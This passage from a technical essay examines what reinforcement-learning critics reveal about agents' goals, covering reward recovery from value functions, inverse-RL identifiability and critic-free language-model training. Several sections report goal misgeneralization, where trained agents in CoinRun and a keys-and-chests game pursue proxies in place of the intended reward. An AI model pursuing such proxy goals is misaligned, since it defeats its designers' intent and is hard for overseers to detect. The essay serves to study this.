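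Predicting five rewards also does not ensure that the features contain everything relevant to value. Yang and colleagues prove that if features determine the distribution of the next T rewards for every action sequence, then the best policy based on them loses at most 2γᵀ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward. At their settings, T = 5 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 190 times that reward. Since no two values can differ by more than 200 times that reward, the bound guarantees almost nothing. In a long corridor with a reward at one end, the next five rewards are the same for all states too far away to reach it in five steps, and only the critic's value loss would separate those states.

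### What the choice of loss tells an interpreter

Knowing the auxiliary loss narrows down what to look for. If a critic has learned to predict next states, an interpreter should expect to decode details of the environment that are irrelevant to reward. The dynamics loss of Garcin and colleagues, for example, raised the share of action information in the critic's features to almost 100%. With reward prediction, the features should contain information about immediate reward, which the extra head predicts directly. If an accurate critic has a self-prediction loss and γ is known, an interpreter can combine its value head and feature predictor, as in the proof of Ni and colleagues, to estimate the reward it was trained on without access to the environment.

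When the auxiliary task is to predict random cumulants, much of the reward information may be in the critic's head. In the extreme case, the value loss does not update the features at all. The survey describes agents of this kind that learn their features by predicting random functions of future observations. For a fixed policy, these features pass the replacement test by construction, because only the head learns from the task's reward. The survey's description of *Proto-Value Networks*, which predict future rewards under random conditions, suggests that they are close to this extreme.

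An auxiliary loss can also add information that the value head doesn't use. Suppose the corridor has a reward at each end, and an auxiliary loss has given the critic the constant, left-against-right and ends-against-middle eigenvectors as features. The correct weights are 10, 0 and 1. A probe would recover the agent's side of the corridor perfectly from the left-against-right feature, but that feature has a weight of 0, so it doesn't affect the predicted value. It would affect the value only if the reward changed and the head learned to use it.

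This is not always so clear from the weights. If we replace the constant and the left-against-right pattern with one feature that is 1 in the left half and another that is 1 in the right half, each gets a weight of 5 in the value head. Deleting either feature would lower the values of two states by 5. But because the weights are equal, the predicted value still doesn't depend on which half the agent is in. To find out whether the value head uses a piece of information, an interpreter has to change only that information, here by moving the agent from state 1 to state 4, and check whether the predicted value changes.

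## What a critic can and cannot reveal about an agent's goals

Knowing which information a critic uses might seem to reveal what the agent is trying to achieve, on the argument that the critic encodes the reward and the agent pursues the reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) explains why being able to infer goals this way would be valuable. An agent's objective may stay fairly simple while its behaviour becomes too complex to follow, just as a visitor to an unfamiliar city may know that the car is going to the airport but cannot predict the driver's turns.

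A critic may not reveal an agent's goals. An observer can recover the reward from a critic's values only by also knowing a good deal about the environment and the policy. Even then, agents sometimes pursue something other than the reward they were trained on.

### Recovering the reward from the values

Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

r = V − γPV,

so an observer who knows P and γ can turn an accurate critic's outputs back into rewards without looking at its features. The table starts with the earlier example of a reward at each end of the corridor, where the formula gives the true reward, and then applies it to other critics. Its results come from unrounded values.

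| Critic's values | Transitions assumed | Recovered reward | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5, 4.5, 4.5, 5.5 | Random walk (correct) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 at each end |
| 7.29, 8.1, 9, 10 | Always right (correct) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 at the right end |
| 7.29, 8.1, 9, 10 | Random walk (wrong) | 0.36, 0.77, 0.86, 1.45 | 1 at the right end |
| 1.33, 2.01, 2.99, 3.67 | Random walk (correct) | −0.18, 0.07, 0.43, 0.68 | 1 at the right end |
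| 5.5, 3.5, 2.5, 2.5 | Random walk (correct) | 1.45, −0.1, −0.2, 0.25 | 1 at each end, plus shaping |
| 14.0, 12.6, 11.9, 11.5 | Random walk (correct) | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 at each end, plus 2 per step right |

Assuming the wrong transitions makes the formula produce rewards that do not exist. The agent that always steps right goes from state 3 to state 4, which has a value of 10. Under a random walk from state 3, the average next value would be only 9.05, so the formula attributes the difference of 0.95, discounted to 0.86, to a reward in state 3. An interpreter could easily make this mistake by taking P from the environment's rules instead of from recordings of the agent.

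Small errors in the critic can also cause large errors in the recovered reward. The formula multiplies each pattern in V by 1 − γλ_k, where λ_k is the pattern's eigenvalue. This shrinks the slow patterns that make up most of V, so errors in the fast ones become relatively larger. The values 1.33, 2.01, 2.99 and 3.67, the best fit from the constant and left-against-right eigenvectors, capture 92% of the variation in V between states. But the reward recovered from them captures only 57% of the variation in the true reward and spreads the reward over two states. The problem grows with γ. At γ = 0.99, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100, so a 1% error in its value is as large as the reward.

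With shaping, the calculation is correct but its result is misleading. It gives (1.45, −0.1, −0.2, 0.25), the average reward, including shaping, that the random walker collects in each state. If these were fixed rewards for being in a state, the best plan from every state would be to walk to the left end. From state 4, that would be worth 10.6, compared with 2.5 for staying. But the real shaped reward depends on the step taken, and under it staying in state 4 is worth 7 and walking left only 5.3. The agent therefore goes to the nearer end, as it would without shaping.

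Rewarding particular actions causes the same confusion. When the agent earns 2 for each step to the right, the recovered list (2, 1, 1, 1) makes it look as if the agent should stay at the left end, although the best policy alternates between states 3 and 4. A critic that outputs one value per state averages over actions, so it cannot show which action earned the reward.

### What behaviour leaves open

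Inverse reinforcement learning is the field that tries to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Its theory shows how much a critic could add. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that receives a bonus for acting randomly, equal to α times the entropy of its action probabilities. Its best policy therefore gives every action some probability. They prove that for any such policy π and any list of values v, exactly one reward function makes π optimal and v its value function:

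f(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The corridor has four states and two actions, so there are eight rewards to find. The policy supplies four independent numbers, because the two action probabilities in each state add up to 1. The values supply the other four.

A random walker in the corridor could thus be acting optimally for a reward that is the same at every step, or for one that gives it the values (5.5, 4.5, 4.5, 5.5). Under the second reward, stepping right from state 1 earns 0.9 more than staying there, which exactly offsets moving to a less valuable state. An observer could distinguish these rewards using an accurate critic, but not from the walker's behaviour alone. This is the best theoretical reason to examine critics, although the theorem assumes exact values, an optimal agent and known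 dynamics.

Without a critic, an observer needs more behaviour or more assumptions to infer the reward. As Cao and colleagues recount, Ng and Russell's 2000 method picks the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives, though the behaviour alone does not imply that reward. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics can identify the reward up to a constant, if the two settings differ enough. In the corridor, a second agent with a different γ is enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also considers three environments.

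*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares how precisely different kinds of evidence determine the reward function, assuming a known environment and unlimited data.

| What the observer knows | What stays undetermined about the reward |
|---|---|
| Action values | How an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
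| A policy that takes better actions more often, with known randomness | The same, plus any potential-based shaping |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Action values determine more about the reward than behaviour does. In the corridor, where each action has one outcome, they fix the reward for every step. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the results on behaviour to continuous states and actions. It finds that a change to the reward does not affect an optimal agent's behaviour exactly when the added reward, taken alone, makes none of the agent's actions better or worse than the agent's average. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because its total return from a state is −F whatever the agent does.

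Even a perfectly recovered reward may not predict what an agent would do in another environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a reward can depend on the next state, evidence from one environment does not constrain an action's average reward wherever a new environment changes the action's outcomes. Suppose the corridor gains a door from state 1 to state 4. The critic's values contain no information about the reward for using the door, because that transition was impossible before. The result does not apply to rewards that depend only on the current state and action, so a recovered reward is easier to transfer if the observer has reason to believe it has that form.

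### Agents that pursue something else

An agent does not always pursue its training reward, and this is easiest to see when the environment changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal, even though the reward function was right.

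They also tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned a proxy, something that accompanies reward in training without being the reward. Its values could still be accurate in training, because the coin and the wall at the end always appeared together. The formula r = V − γPV could not show which of the two the critic was responding to, because in the training levels it would place the reward at the end either way.

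The actor had learned a different proxy from the critic's, which was to move right. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable and found that the critic's value peaked just before it. An agent seeking the highest value would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Neither network had training data from beyond the wall, and until that point "move right" and "reach the wall" lead to the same actions. An interpreter relying on the critic would have correctly concluded that the coin did not matter to the agent, but would have wrongly concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

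A critic can also give high values to both means and ends. In another of their environments, the agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and only opening chests gives a reward. After training in levels with twice as many chests as keys, agents were tested in levels with twice as many keys as chests. They went out of their way to collect every key, although half the keys were useless. An accurate critic should value keys when chests are plentiful, because keys lead to reward. A high value for a key therefore does not show whether the agent will treat keys as a goal in themselves.

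The proxies depend on the training data. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. The proxies also depend on details that are hard to foresee. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

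Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a small maze, then trained copies of them on a second object, giving 108 agents in all. To measure each agent's preferences, they placed it in mazes containing two objects, with 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they scored the objects so that a larger difference in score meant a more reliable choice. Scores fitted to some pairs predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, so the agents' preferences were largely consistent even in situations that training had not covered.

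Agents kept their preferences from the first stage of training through the second, including those for features the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned much less about the second goal's other feature. What an agent pursues therefore does not depend only on the current reward. This makes it harder to infer an agent's goals from its critic, though Brown and Young measured only behaviour. In a second-stage maze that contains only the new goal, an old preference does not affect the return, so an accurate critic does not need to represent it.

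### How a critic influences the actor

In PPO, a proxy in the critic can affect behaviour only by influencing the actor during training. The actor chooses the actions, so deleting the critic after training would not change what the agent does. Value-based agents such as DQN instead choose the action with the highest estimated value, so their action values show which actions they will take, but not why.

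During training, PPO uses the critic to calculate each action's advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The usual method sums the TD errors from that step onward, multiplying the weight by γλ at each step, where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses. If λ = 1, all the critic's later estimates cancel, leaving the observed return minus the critic's value for the current state. That state value does not depend on the action taken, so it does not change which actions training favours on average. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that an inaccurate critic in this case makes the actor's updates noisier without biasing them.

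If λ is below 1, the critic's errors can change what the actor learns. Suppose the corridor has a reward at each end and the critic overestimates state 4 by 1. With λ = 0, the advantage of stepping right from state 3 rises from 0.45 to 1.35 while that of stepping left remains −0.45, so the difference between them doubles. With λ = 1, the error in state 4 does not affect this difference.

The Crafter agent of Naderi and colleagues used λ = 0.8, so its critic's treatment of the inventory as a sign of progress could have influenced the actor. The evidence that it did is mixed. The critic gives a lower value to stone when the agent holds a wood pickaxe, yet the agent routinely mines stone. The critic's low values fit the agent's habit of walking into lava but do not fully explain it. In 28% of the lava cases the predicted return was not negative, so ending the episode would not have improved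 on it. In 99.2% of the lava cases, food, water or energy was at 2 or below, out of a maximum of 9, which may be closer to what the actor responds to.

A critic may contain information that is irrelevant to choosing actions, such as the number of remaining parts in Garcin and colleagues' assembly-line example. Someone who found this number in the critic and concluded that the agent cared about it would be wrong.

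### What map-like and reward-specific features add

Map-like features are evidence about what a critic can distinguish, but agents with opposite goals can have critics with the same features. If a corridor critic's features are the four eigenvectors of the transition matrix P, moving the reward from the right end to the left changes the weight on the left-against-right feature from −1.80 to 1.80. The weight on the alternating feature also changes sign, and the other two weights stay the same.

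The head is more informative in this case because multiplying each of its weights by 1 − γλ_k gives the corresponding coefficient of the reward. This is the same calculation as r = V − γPV, so it requires the same knowledge of the dynamics and fails in the same ways.

The lack of a map in a critic's last layer is weak evidence that the agent can't do something. The actor may have a separate network with different features, and an earlier layer of the critic may separate states that the last layer merges. A map doesn't guarantee ability either, because the actor might not use it.

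Reward-specific features are more useful for forming hypotheses about an agent's goals, and particularly for finding flaws in the reward. In Crafter, for example, the critic predicts values near zero after the agent collects the diamond, and there is no penalty for entering lava. Together, these show that the reward gave the agent little reason to stay alive.

Goal misgeneralization is harder to detect than a badly specified reward because the reward itself is correct. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent with a badly specified reward still scores highly on it, whereas an agent that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly when the environment changes. An accurate critic could help to expose a badly specified reward by showing what is rewarded. To detect goal misgeneralization, the interpreter needs to know what the actor learned, and the CoinRun result shows that the critic can be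 wrong about this.

### Evidence for a claim about goals

Editing states can show whether a critic depends on the reward or a proxy, if the edits separate features that occurred together in training. Michaud and colleagues suggest generating hypotheses with saliency maps, which show how sensitive an output is to each part of the input, and then testing them with handmade inputs. They applied this approach to networks trained to predict immediate reward, which are not critics but raise the same problem of interpretation.

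In one grid, the goal was in one of two corners, and the agent received a reward of 1 when it covered the goal. The saliency map suggested that the network used only the state after the move and output a reward whenever no goal was visible. Editing confirmed this. Removing the goal produced an output near 1, although the agent had not reached it. With a goal in both corners, the output was near 0 when the agent reached one, because the other was still visible.

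Despite this apparently serious error, a policy trained on the flawed network did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a grid with two goals. The outputs near 0 at a goal were still higher than the slightly negative ones elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues conclude that existing interpretability methods can show when a reward function's output changes but not directly how this affects behaviour. They also imagine a disastrous case in which some object removes all the goals from the grid and the network rewards the agent for reaching it.

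An edit to a critic therefore needs to be paired with a test of the agent's behaviour in a situation where the candidate goals lead to different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives an example with keys and chests, in which the proxy goal rewards collecting keys as well as chests. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent pursuing either goal will behave much the same. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the proxy usually leads to long detours for useless keys. An interpreter could also use these levels to test the critic, by adding a key to the inventory when it already holds enough for every chest. If the critic's value estimate rises, it has not learned that the extra key is worthless.

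A second line of evidence would be the missing comparison between critics trained on the same experience with different rewards. It could show that the critics' features reflect the training reward, but not what the agent's goals are. To learn about the agent's goals, researchers would also have to train actors on each reward and check whether the differences between the critics predict what the actors do in new situations. They would need to use several random seeds for each reward, because two actors trained on the same reward may learn different proxies for it.

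Behavioural tests like those of Brown and Young could be used to compare the critic's values with the actor's choices. A researcher could show the critic a maze with two objects, remove each in turn, and record how much the value falls. The critic ranks an object higher if removing it lowers the value more. If the actor usually chooses the higher-ranked object, including in pairs it never saw in training, the critic is a useful guide to the actor's preferences. If the actor's choices don't match the critic's ranking, as in CoinRun, the interpreter should trust the choices.

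We should also check that the agent's behaviour is goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues estimate the probability that an agent on a recorded path was pursuing some reward rather than following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, this probability was 0.9999 for an agent that walked to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got stuck after starting from a new position. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and its result depends on which rewards the researcher considers possible.

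To test whether the critic caused a preference, a researcher could change the critic during training. For example, they could train two agents that differ only in whether the critic can see the inventory, then compare the actors. If the inventory affects only the choices of the actor whose critic could see it, that would be better evidence of the critic's influence than any similarity between the critic and the actor after training.

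### Language models trained without a critic

Many language models have no critic to examine. Early systems trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, had one. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, it was typically a copy of the language model with an output that predicted a single number. Training has since shifted towards methods without a critic, such as GRPO.

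GRPO generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group average. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5. In the method's basic form, every token (piece of text) in the two good answers then receives an advantage of 0.5, and every token in the other two receives −0.5. GRPO avoids training a second large model as a critic, and it often works better when a critic would be inaccurate. It never estimates the value of a partly written answer, so no network learns V.

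An interpreter can still study the model's behaviour, its internal activity, and the source of the scores. If the scores come from a separate reward model, the methods of Michaud and colleagues apply to it directly. A critic would add little information about the reward itself. When the only score comes at the end and there is no discounting, an accurate critic's value for a partial answer equals the average value after the next token. The formula r = V − γPV therefore gives zero until the answer is complete, and then gives the score that the trainers already had.

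Some researchers are bringing critics back because critics can assign credit to individual tokens. But conventional critics, which predict the value directly, may be unreliable outside their training data, where claims about goals matter most. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares a conventional critic with a generative one. The generative critic's squared error was modestly lower on the training problems and more than 50% lower on a set of harder competition problems. The paper also reports that the conventional critic deteriorates as training takes the language model further from its starting point.

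The new critics may also have information that the agent lacks. Venkatraman and colleagues give their critic extra information during training, such as the correct answer or the other answers in the group and their scores. In tests with a small language model, this improved learning on logic puzzles, code reasoning and Sudoku. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the critic was given the completed grid and the language model only the unfinished puzzle. A feature in this critic that tracks whether a move matches the solution would therefore show how the critic evaluates the move, but the language model might have no such feature.
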